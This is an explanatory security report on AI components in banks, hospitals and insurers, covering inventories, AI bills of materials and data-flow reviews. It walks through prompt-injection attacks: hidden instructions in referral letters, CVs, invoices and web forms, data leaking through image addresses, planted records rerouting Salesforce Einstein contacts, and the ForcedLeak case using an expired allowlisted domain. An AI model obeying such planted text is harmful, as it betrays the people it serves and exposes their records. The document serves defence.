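# Security of AI components embedded in applications, including agents in regulated industries

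## How an AI component changes an application's security

An AI component is a machine-learning model, or an agent built on one, that runs as part of a deployed application. A bank's payment system may contain a model that scores transfers for fraud. A hospital's record system may contain a language model that summarises a patient's notes, and an insurer's claims portal may contain an agent that reads a claim, looks up the policy and drafts a payment. Securing these components requires the usual application security (logins, patched servers, encrypted storage) and some additional work, because their inputs can make them fail in ways that ordinary code does not.

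If a payroll system sends employees' questions to a language model, the model runs every time someone asks, and its behaviour depends on text that arrives after release. Code review cannot cover that text because most of it does not exist at the time of the review. This is a separate subject from the security of AI coding tools. If a programmer only uses a language model to write the payroll system, the model is not part of the shipped application, and reviewers can inspect the code like any other.

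### Three kinds of component

For security purposes, the useful way to classify AI components is by what they can output. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in the security controls it is preparing for AI systems, with separate use cases for predictive, generative and agent systems.

A predictive model returns a score, a class or a measurement, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent or the outline of a possible tumour on a scan. NIST gives credit underwriting as an example. An attacker cannot give such a model instructions, but can still slightly alter an input to make the output wrong, or corrupt the data the model learned from. Either attack does damage only through the model's output and what the application does with it.

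Some language-model features only take in text and return text to a person. They can summarise a complaint, draft a letter, or use the firm's policy documents to answer a question. They may read a lot of data, including confidential records, but they change nothing outside the conversation.

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, which are functions such as a database query, an email or a payment. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe it as a loop. At each step *t* the agent takes in an observation *O*, updates its memory *M*, writes a plan *Z*, picks an action from its tools, and receives feedback *E* on what the action did. For security the important line is the memory update:

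$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

The function μ combines the new observation, the previous plan and the previous feedback into the memory that the agent carries forward. If part of the observation came from a web page or a letter, its text can stay in memory and influence later actions, so a sentence the agent reads at step two can change a payment at step nine. In a feature that answers once and stores nothing, the same sentence can spoil only one answer. Ordinary mistakes can also do more damage, since, as Arunkumar and colleagues point out, a fabrication that would be incorrect text in a chatbot becomes a concrete failure once the model can modify files or run code.

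Many products contain more than one kind of AI component. The insurer's agent may read a fraud score from a predictive model, in which case it is exposed to that model's weaknesses as well as its own.

### One request through a hospital assistant

A nurse asks a hypothetical AI assistant for ward staff whether Mrs Hale's potassium result has come back and when her next clinic appointment is.

1. The developer has already written a set of instructions, the system prompt. It tells the model to answer from the record, to date every result and to give no advice on doses.
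2. The nurse's question arrives with her login, so ordinary code knows who is asking.
3. Ordinary code searches the record store and picks out passages that look relevant. This is retrieval. It finds the laboratory result and a referral letter from a GP practice, which a clerk scanned last week.
4. The application joins the system prompt, the question and the two documents into one text, with markers showing where each piece begins. This text is the context, and it is all that the model receives.
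5. The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured request to the appointments system containing Mrs Hale's patient number. The model cannot run anything itself. Application code reads the request, checks it (or fails to) and sends it on, often with the application's own credentials and not the nurse's.
6. The appointments system returns a date and a free-text note that a receptionist typed. The application adds this tool result to the context and calls the model again.
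7. The model writes its answer, and the application displays it on the nurse's screen, perhaps turning web addresses into links or loading images as it does so.

By the end, the context holds text by at least four authors: the developer, the nurse, the GP practice and the receptionist. Only the developer and the nurse should be giving the assistant instructions. Some assistants also save notes between sessions, and when those notes are added to later contexts, it is less clear where their content came from. Everything in the list except the model's own writing is ordinary code, which engineers can test and constrain with their usual methods.

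### Commands and data in one sequence

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language applications use to query databases. Suppose a search page builds its query by pasting the surname a user types between single quotation marks. The query works for Hale, but the apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early, so the database tries to parse the rest of the name as part of the command and returns an error. In an attack called SQL injection, the attacker types an apostrophe followed by text that the database can run as a command.

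Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the surname separately. The database treats the surname only as a value, so it cannot become part of the command, whatever it contains.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives its context as a sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that models process, and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. The markers that separate the system prompt from the documents are tokens in the same sequence. Model developers train their models to rank the sources of text, typically with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. This training makes models tend to follow the ranking, but nothing in how they work enforces it.

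*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes a case in which a line in a tool result overrode the operator's policy without any attack. A model had to write a data response for an accounts service under five incompatible rules for naming the fields. The operator's policy called for `accountNumber`, a configuration file for `AccountNumber`, the user for `account-number`, a tool result for `ACCOUNT_NUMBER` and a saved note for `account_number`. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, read the configuration tool again and wrote its fields in capitals, as the tool result specified.

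One study scored nearly 1.9 million replies to conflicting instructions from 14 open-weight models. In every Qwen model, later lines usually overrode an operator's policy sent first, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss models the policy usually took precedence when the model acted on an instruction at all. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first took precedence between 72% and 95% of the time, compared with between 23% and 63% when a message boundary separated them. Which instruction a model follows therefore depends partly on its position, which has nothing to do with its authority. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines flagged or hedged the conflict, so a person reading the answer would rarely learn of it. The scenarios test clashes between instructions, not attacks, and the largest model has 122 billion parameters, so the figures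 don't show how often an attacker would succeed against a leading commercial model.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause of prompt injection inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from a model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to text that was written like a user's message but marked as tool output. For three models, the classifier put the probability of user text at between 79% and 88%. That probability would have been close to zero if the models had relied on the marker, so they were judging the text's role by its style.

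This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Measuring the confusion requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital renting a hosted model does not have, so the method is more useful for explaining the weakness than for helping a buyer measure it.

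### Why the SQL comparison misleads

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security staff who know web applications tend to group the two together and then expect an equivalent fix.

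He argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A database distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and the fixes for SQL injection work by enforcing that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can try to add one by detecting injection attempts, training models to prefer real instructions and marking which text is data, but the underlying technology still lacks it. Designers should therefore work on reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

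The gpt-oss results suggest that a trained ranking can be fairly strong, but it gives designers no guarantee, whereas a parameterised query holds for every input. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works. Better training is still worthwhile because it makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

David C also draws a parallel with SQL injection, which he describes as rare in websites today after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. That may be too optimistic, since MITRE, a US non-profit, ranked SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. SQL injection has lasted this long despite having a complete and well-documented fix, so organisations should plan on living with a flaw that has no such fix.

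### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text into the chat box. The term dates from 2022, when people were getting chatbots to ignore their developers' instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policy. The two overlap, but an injected instruction can be as innocuous as a request to forward a file, which breaks no safety policy and is a problem only because it came from someone without the authority to make it.

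In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to fetch later, without ever touching the application itself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research, they noted, had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They tested indirect injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. Text that human visitors to a web page could not see was enough to steer the assistant reading it. They also listed emails, stored documents and images among the other possible routes, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The consequences they examined included stolen conversations, fraud, slanted summaries, and instructions that persist across sessions because the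 model has copied them into its memory. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the experiments of 2026 found the same underlying weakness in newer ones.

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. A candidate with no account on the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. NIST lists résumé review as an example of predictive AI, and a conventional scoring model might well do the job. Such a model would not follow the hidden line as an instruction. Knowing an application's task is therefore not enough to determine which kind of component performs it or which attacks apply.

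Regulated organisations are exposed to indirect prompt injection because much of their work begins with a document from an outsider, such as a claim form, referral letter, bank statement or complaint. An attacker can reach the assistant without a password by submitting a document that someone will later ask it about.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on a shared computer. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user didn't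 have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it destroyed the billing records. Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to the request, so that a user who names a file must also supply the right to write to it.

A hospital assistant that reads referral letters can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The assistant's credentials may open every patient's record, while the letter's author can open none. If the model treats a sentence in the letter as an instruction to fetch another patient's notes, the record system receives a valid request from a trusted application. Running the tools under the nurse's own permissions reduces the exposure, but an instruction in the letter could still make the assistant retrieve anything the nurse is allowed to see.

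Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider this the most dangerous pattern in agents. They want a system to know who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it. This is hard to reconstruct when the model issues a tool call with no record of the text that prompted it. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers cannot repair a model the way they could repair the compiler, so the dependable limits have to be in the tools and permissions around the model.

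The harm a successful prompt injection does depends mostly on the rest of the application. The same sentence in the same referral letter could succeed every time and still do more harm in one application than in another.

| Application | What the model can reach | What the injection can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser with plain-text output | That one letter | A false or incomplete summary |
| Record assistant whose answers can load links and images | Every record that the search can return | Patient details leave inside a web address in the answer |
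| Agent with record, email and booking tools | Records, outgoing mail, the appointment book | An outsider receives the records, or appointments disappear |

David C suggests estimating the impact of an attack by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. For example, Ye and colleagues cite work in which an emailed invitation could let attackers locate a person, take data and switch on a boiler.

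In a hospital or a bank, an assessor has to extend the rule and ask what people and other programs do with the model's output, as well as what the model can call. The summariser in the table looks nearly safe by the rule because it has no tools, but a doctor who prescribes from a summary that leaves out an allergy can seriously harm a patient. The recruiter's CV scorer can keep someone from getting a job without sending any email.

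### What regulation changes

An AI component has the same weakness in a bank as in an online shop, but the bank has more legal obligations. The law protects many of the records that enter the model's context, so the bank may have to report a leak to a regulator and to the people affected. Some outputs help decide whether a person gets a loan, a benefit or insurance cover, and data-protection law in the EU and the UK sets conditions on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

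A company that buys its model from a supplier still holds these duties. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority intends to apply existing rules to banks' agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). These include the senior managers regime, which holds bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. The authority's Mills Review of AI in retail finance followed in July 2026. In the law firm Freshfields' summary (2026), the central change is from AI that assists people to AI that they delegate to. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), expects that change to require careful analysis of outsourcing and accountability, particularly where firms deploy agents that act for them or for their customers. A bank that deploys an agent now takes on these duties while much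 of how they apply to agents is still undecided.

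## Finding the AI components in a regulated organisation's software

A bank or hospital has to know which AI components it has before it can secure them. Many organisations don't know, partly because suppliers build models into software bought for other purposes. The remedy is an inventory that lists every AI component and its named owner. A regulator may also ask to see this inventory.

For security, each entry should record what the component reads, what it outputs and what it can change. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* similarly advises device makers to examine what each AI feature does, who receives its output, and whether that output informs a decision, recommends an action or takes effect without further review.

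An entry should cover one use of a model. If a bank rents a single language model for its complaints desk and for searching the staff handbook, the two uses need separate entries because the model reads different data and has different permissions in each.

### What the components do in each sector

The last column of this table includes changes that a person or ordinary code makes because of the output.

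| Component | Reads | Outputs | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Payment details, device, account history | A score | Whether the payment goes through |
| Credit decision | Application, credit file, income | A risk estimate or a decision | Whether the applicant gets a loan, and at what price |
| Bank's customer assistant | Customer's messages, account data, help pages | Replies, referrals to staff | Account settings, if it has tools for them |
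| Payment agent | Customer's instructions, bills, sellers' pages | Payment requests | Account balances |
| Imaging device | Scans or photographs | A finding, outline or measurement | Diagnosis, referral, the order in which doctors read scans |
| Consultation note-taker | Speech of doctor and patient | A draft note | The patient's record, once the doctor accepts the note |
| Record assistant | Notes, letters, test results | Answers and summaries | Treatment decisions; bookings, if it has tools for them |
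| Patient chatbot | Patient's messages, sometimes the record | Information or advice | What the patient does next |
| Insurance claims agent | Claim form, photographs, invoices, policy | An assessment, a draft payment | The claim's status and the payout |
| Tender screening in government | Bids for public contracts | Warnings of suspicious patterns | Whom investigators look into |
| Industrial control | Sensor readings, maintenance logs | Fault warnings, recommended settings | Machine settings, if it connects to the controller |

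Ordinary code compares a fraud or credit model's score with a threshold and then holds the payment or declines the loan, so the entry should also name that code. These models are very common. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banks by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. Of these banks, 299 used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions, counting older machine learning as well as language models.

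The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes an unnamed firm whose customer chatbot checks conversations against a live list of signs of vulnerability and flags customers who may need a human adviser. Editing that list can change who gets help, so the list belongs in the chatbot's inventory entry.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* treats payment agents as an emerging use, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports several pilots among applicants to the Financial Conduct Authority's testing schemes. The Mills Review, as quoted by CIO Dive, anticipates that some firms may let customers' own agents interact directly with their infrastructure. A bank can list each interface these agents use to read data or start payments, even though it cannot inventory software on a customer's phone.

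In health, imaging devices are mostly predictive models with a narrow task. LumineticsCore, which the technology vendor IntuitionLabs mentions in its guide to authorised devices, checks photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for signs of eye disease. A patient chatbot is harder to describe because its role can shift during a conversation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes the US Food and Drug Administration's concern that an exchange may begin by informing a patient and end by directing them. The agency is also asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes such a function any less directive. The inventory should therefore describe what the chatbot can tell patients, which may go well beyond its stated purpose.

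Public bodies run some of these components on material from the organisations they police. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority scans tender data for signs of cartels with its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority is building an agent to help supervise around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. It also plans to use generative AI (models that produce text or images) to review documents submitted by firms, which have an interest in what the model concludes.

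For insurance claims and industrial control, the last column needs the closest attention. A claims agent that drafts a payment for a person to approve needs different protection from one that releases the payment, as does a factory model that warns an engineer about a worn bearing from one that slows the machine. In each case, the two versions may use the same model and differ only in a configuration setting, so whoever writes the entry should check the setting rather than rely on the product's description.

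### The FDA's list of medical devices

Hospitals in the United States can start their search with the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices. IntuitionLabs reports that the list reached 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and states that as of September the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a language model.

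A hospital could run several language models without finding any of them on the FDA's list, because the list covers only medical devices, and software that drafts notes or searches records may fall outside the legal definition of a device. The list is also incomplete for devices. The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in the summaries of authorisation documents, and has said it will explore ways to tag devices built on large general-purpose models.

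A hospital can still usefully match the list against its own equipment register. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the list can be downloaded as a spreadsheet and gives each device's name, company, submission number, decision date, review panel and product code. From those fields, a hospital can learn that a scanner it owns contains a model, but not which software version it installed or which of its systems the scanner can reach.

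Most matches will be in radiology. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices, 78% of which were in radiology. Only three of the 1,357 had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, so a listing is not proof that a device helps patients.

### How common the components are

The main source for British finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

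Only 105 firms answered the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of these, 80%, or 84 firms, had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks the answers down by autonomy, and a firm could report more than one level:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
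| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 46% figure matters more for security than the 2% figure, which attracted most of the attention, because an agent that works within fixed rules can still do damage if an attacker asks for something the rules allow. The proportion may rise if firms continue the move towards delegation that the FCA's *Mills Review* describes.

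However, the 80% probably overstates how many firms have an agent inside a deployed application. The most common types were coding agents, which are tools for building software, and office-productivity agents. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, although planned deployments would raise that to 34%. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes.

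Surveys elsewhere give very different figures for agent use. In 2026, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local licensed affiliates and found that 30% of responding institutions used agents, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A research institute in the city put the figure at 13% in a survey the same year, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The regulator sampled large groups, which may explain much of the gap, and the surveys may also have counted different things as agents. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* covers a global survey in which around 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage.

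All these figures depend on what firms know about their own software. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 92% of banks reported at least one language model developed or run outside formal governance. SAS has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells risk software, but if the finding is even roughly right, many banks are reporting from incomplete inventories.

The British survey also shows that the gaps are likely to be in third-party AI. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems, up from 17% in 2022. They supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI.

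### Discovery methods and what they miss

**Code and dependency scans** search an organisation's source code and installed packages for signs of a model, such as a library that calls a hosted model, a stored model file or a supplier's access key. A scan is easy to repeat at every release, and it shows engineers exactly where data enters the model. However, it needs the source code, so it misses bought software and assistants that staff build in drag-and-drop tools. It can also miss older predictive models, such as a credit scorecard, which may be just a table of weights in a database that uses no AI library.

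**Network logs** record which outside addresses the organisation's computers contact, so they can expose an undeclared component that sends traffic to a known model supplier. They won't reveal a model that runs on the organisation's own machines and makes no outside connections. Traffic to a large cloud provider is ambiguous, since the same provider may supply both file storage and language models. If a software supplier calls a model from its own servers, the organisation's logs show only staff using the supplier's product.

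**Supplier questionnaires** can reveal those hidden calls if the questions are specific. A company that calls its scoring model "analytics" may answer "no" to "Do you use AI?" It is better to ask which features send customer data to a model, who runs that model, what the feature can change and who can switch it on. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to include service providers that themselves depend on AI tools. The answers depend on what the person filling in the form knows, and they can go out of date as soon as the supplier returns it. This is a serious limitation in British finance, where 81% of full-survey respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important third-party systems.

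**Contract review** can reveal subcontractors, permitted uses of data and any duty to give notice of changes. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists model updates and transparency about training data among the points that firms now negotiate. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), participants complained that negotiations took longer because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew regulated firms' obligations. Even a good contract shows only what a supplier is allowed to do, and an old one might allow "improvements to the service" without mentioning AI.

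The most serious gap is in detecting AI features that a supplier switches on inside software the organisation has already approved. Suppose a hospital approved a document-management system in 2023, and this spring the supplier added a button that uses a language model to summarise letters from outsiders. The hospital's code hasn't changed, staff still connect to the same web address, the questionnaire is three years old, and the contract permits improvements. All four methods therefore give the same results as they did before the button was added.

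Someone has to look at the product itself to find such a feature. An administrator can compare its settings before and after each release, read the release notes and ask the staff who use it every day what has changed. Suppliers' notices of new subcontractors can also help, because a supplier that adds an AI feature often subcontracts to a model company. For new contracts, the organisation can ask for advance notice of AI features and insist that they stay off until it approves them. An organisation with little time should probably start with the bought products that hold its most sensitive records, even though scanning its own code is easier.

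### A complete entry: the complaints assistant

Tarnbrook Bank is a fictional British retail bank whose complaints assistant helps about 60 case handlers. When a complaint arrives, the assistant reads it, looks up the customer's account, finds the relevant policy and writes a summary. It then drafts a reply and may propose a small goodwill payment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of complaints; a named engineer runs it from day to day |
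| Kind | Agent, plus a predictive model that scores complaints for signs of customer vulnerability |
| Suppliers | An outside company hosts the language model; Tarnbrook built the scoring model; a third company supplies the case-management software |
| Reads from outside | Emails, web forms, scanned letters and attachments |
| Reads from the bank | Customer profiles, 24 months of transactions, earlier complaints, complaints policy, closed cases |
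| Outputs | Summary, draft reply and proposed payment, on a screen that displays links and loads images |
| Tools | Search customer records; search policies and closed cases; send an acknowledgement email; save a case note; queue a goodwill payment of up to £100 |
| Acts without approval | Sends acknowledgements to the address on the complaint; saves case notes |
| Acts after approval | A handler sends the reply and releases the payment |
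| Access | A shared service account that can open every retail customer's record |
| Memory | Case notes, which the assistant reads again if the case reopens |
| Outward channels | Acknowledgement emails, approved replies, links and images on the handler's screen, requests to the model's host |
| Supplier features | Attachment summariser in the case-management software, on since August 2026 |
| Unknown | Which company's model runs the summariser, and whether that company keeps the documents |
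| If switched off | Handlers write summaries and replies themselves; a duty manager reads every complaint for signs of vulnerability |
| Last checked | 2 November 2026, by comparing the entry with live settings and permissions |

Tarnbrook's engineers wrote most of the assistant, so a code scan found it easily. The scan missed the attachment summariser, which the supplier had switched on for all its customers. A complaints manager noticed it when a handler asked why attachments had begun to arrive with summaries. The assistant also reads those summaries, so text from an outsider may now pass through two companies' models before a handler sees it.

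The access field took the most work. According to the design document, the assistant could open "the customer's record", meaning the record of the person complaining. An engineer tested the service account and found that it could open any retail customer's record, because the project team had reused an account from the case-management system. Whoever fills in this field should test the live permissions, since a design document describes only the intended access.

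The "unknown" field is useful because a blank could mean either that there is nothing to report or that nobody asked. Tarnbrook assigns each unknown to a person and sets a date for an answer.

### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, services and tools in an application. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the ordinary packages in a program. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, both have fields for AI. Part of Tarnbrook's list might look like this in CycloneDX:

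```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "vulnerability-score", "version": "3.2"},
    {"type": "data", "name": "complaints-policy-index", "version": "2026-10-01"},
    {"type": "file", "name": "system-prompt", "version": "14"}
  ],
  "services": [
    {"name": "hosted-language-model", "version": "2026-08"},
    {"name": "payment-queue"}
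  ]
}
```

A fuller list would add licences, the source of each dataset and a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a researcher reports a flaw in a model, the bank can search all its lists for the model's name and version and quickly find the affected applications. It can also compare the lists from two releases to see what changed.

It is hard to know which changes to record. According to Mondaq's account of the FDA discussion paper, the parts of a medical product that can change include the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic (the code that decides which step comes next). Tarnbrook can give version numbers to its own prompts and retrieval settings. It has no file to fingerprint for the hosted model, so it has to rely on the version number the supplier reports. If the supplier changes the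 model but keeps the same number, the assistant's behaviour changes without any change to Tarnbrook's list.

A parts list cannot record some facts, such as how a model will respond to a particular letter. The training data field may be blank or hold only a general description, because suppliers often do not disclose their training data. A correct name and version also do not prove that nobody tampered with the model before it reached the bank. Proving that requires separate checks on the supplier.

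The list also leaves out most of the bank's own decisions. "Payment-queue" shows that the assistant connects to the payments system, but not that the limit is £100 or that a handler must release the money. Tarnbrook therefore links the bill of materials to the inventory entry and generates a new list automatically at each release. The head of complaints reviews the entry whenever a tool, permission or supplier feature changes, and every three months even if nobody has reported a change.

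## Tracing how outside text could reach private data and leave

Tarnbrook Bank's inventory entry for its complaints assistant has separate fields for what the assistant reads and how information can leave it. A data-flow review connects the two. The reviewer looks for any route by which an outsider's text could make the assistant open private records and send them somewhere the outsider can read them. Because a language model may follow instructions wherever they appear in its context, the reviewer starts by assuming that an injection has already worked.

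### How to carry out the review

1. List every source an outsider can write to. What matters is who could have typed the text, not which system stores it. A sales enquiry may sit in the company's own database, but a stranger typed it into a web form. Reviewers easily miss file names, calendar invitations, the reference line on a bank transfer, and notes that an agent saved after reading something from outside.
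2. List every private store the component can read, going by its live permissions.
3. List every outward channel, including those that nobody designed as a way to send data.
4. Check whether one session connects all three. A session lasts from an empty context until the application clears it. If the agent saves notes, any later session that reads them belongs to the same route, because an instruction can survive in the notes.
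5. For each complete route, pick a connection to remove, and then check what the remaining connections still allow.

The third step usually takes the longest, since many outward channels look like display features.

| Outward channel | How the data leaves | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image from an address that contains the data | Nothing beyond opening the answer |
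| Link in an answer | The browser requests a page whose address contains the data | Click the link |
| Link preview | A messaging service fetches the page to build a preview | Nothing |
| Network lookup | Finding a website sends its name, which can contain data, to a server that the site's owner controls | Nothing |
| Email or message tool | The agent writes the data in the message | Nothing, unless the tool requires approval |
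| Shared record | The agent writes the data in an event, ticket or document that an outsider can open | Nothing |

Images can carry private data out because a web address can contain almost any text. If a model writes an image address that ends in a customer's phone number, the browser sends the number to the image's server when it requests the picture. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, traces the technique to a demonstration by the researcher Johann Rehberger against a Bing agent in June 2023.

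### Willison's test and Meta's Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, argued that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over data, so the designer should remove at least one.

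Meta adapted the idea in October 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that outlasts the answer, such as a record, a booking or a payment. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta's rule requires supervision, for example by a person who approves each action.

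The two rules differ mainly in the third property. Willison's covers only ways for data to get out, because his test is about theft, while Meta's also covers damage done inside the organisation. Meta also allows an agent to have all three properties under supervision, which makes its rule easier to adopt and to satisfy on paper.

| Application | Willison's test | Rule of Two | What an injection could still do |
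|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads outside emails and customer records, and can send email | Fails | Needs supervision | Send out customer records |
| Agent reads outside emails and customer records, and can edit contact details but send nothing | Passes | Needs supervision | Change where the company's future messages go |
| Agent reads public comments and posts replies, with no private data | Passes | Passes | Publish a fraudster's phone number under an official name |
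| Assistant reads letters and patient records, and shows a doctor plain text | Passes | Passes | Omit an allergy from the summary |

Researchers have demonstrated something close to the second row. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, planted records in a customer database that Salesforce's Einstein assistant could read. When a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases, the planted text could make Einstein reroute customer contacts through the attacker's domains. No data has to leave during that session, because the leak happens later, when staff email their customers as usual and the mail system delivers the messages to the attacker. A reviewer who checks only outward channels would miss this, so the list of channels should include any stored address that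 another system uses to send data.

The third row shows a weakness in both tests. Untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm without any private data, as Willison himself pointed out when he reviewed Meta's rule.

For regulated organisations, the fourth row is probably the most important. For example, an insurer's agent might read a garage's invoice and the customer's policy, then recommend a payout. A hidden line in the invoice raises the recommendation from £900 to £4,000, and a claims handler approves it. The agent passes both tests because no data has left and it has changed nothing. A reviewer can catch this case by asking how the person or program that acts on the output would notice if it were false. A handler who sees only the recommendation would not notice, but would have a reasonable chance if the screen also showed the invoice total and the policy limit,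 both taken from the original documents by ordinary code.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and complaints. Its Agentforce platform lets those companies build agents that work on the records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, puts an enquiry form on a company's public website and saves each submission in the CRM as a "lead", or possible customer. Together, the two features let a stranger write text that an agent with access to customer records will later read.

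Noma Security, an Israeli start-up, reported the resulting flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 on the industry's ten-point scale, which is critical. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

The attacker submitted an enquiry with instructions in its description field. The instructions stayed in the database until an employee made a routine request for Agentforce to process the lead. The agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, which included querying the CRM for information about leads. It put the results in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested.

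A browser safeguard should have stopped the last step. Salesforce's pages carry a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. One domain on that list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma bought it and was able to receive the data there because the domain was still on the list. Willison (2025) called ForcedLeak a classic case of his trifecta.

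Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September 2025, required an administrator to approve any external address that an agent generated or called, using a list called Trusted URLs. Noma published its findings on 25 September. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) relays Noma's account that Salesforce began investigating as soon as it heard of the flaw.

In the notice that The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce described the list as a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". That description is accurate, but the fix was significantly limited because it did not stop the injection itself and depended on the list catching every address.

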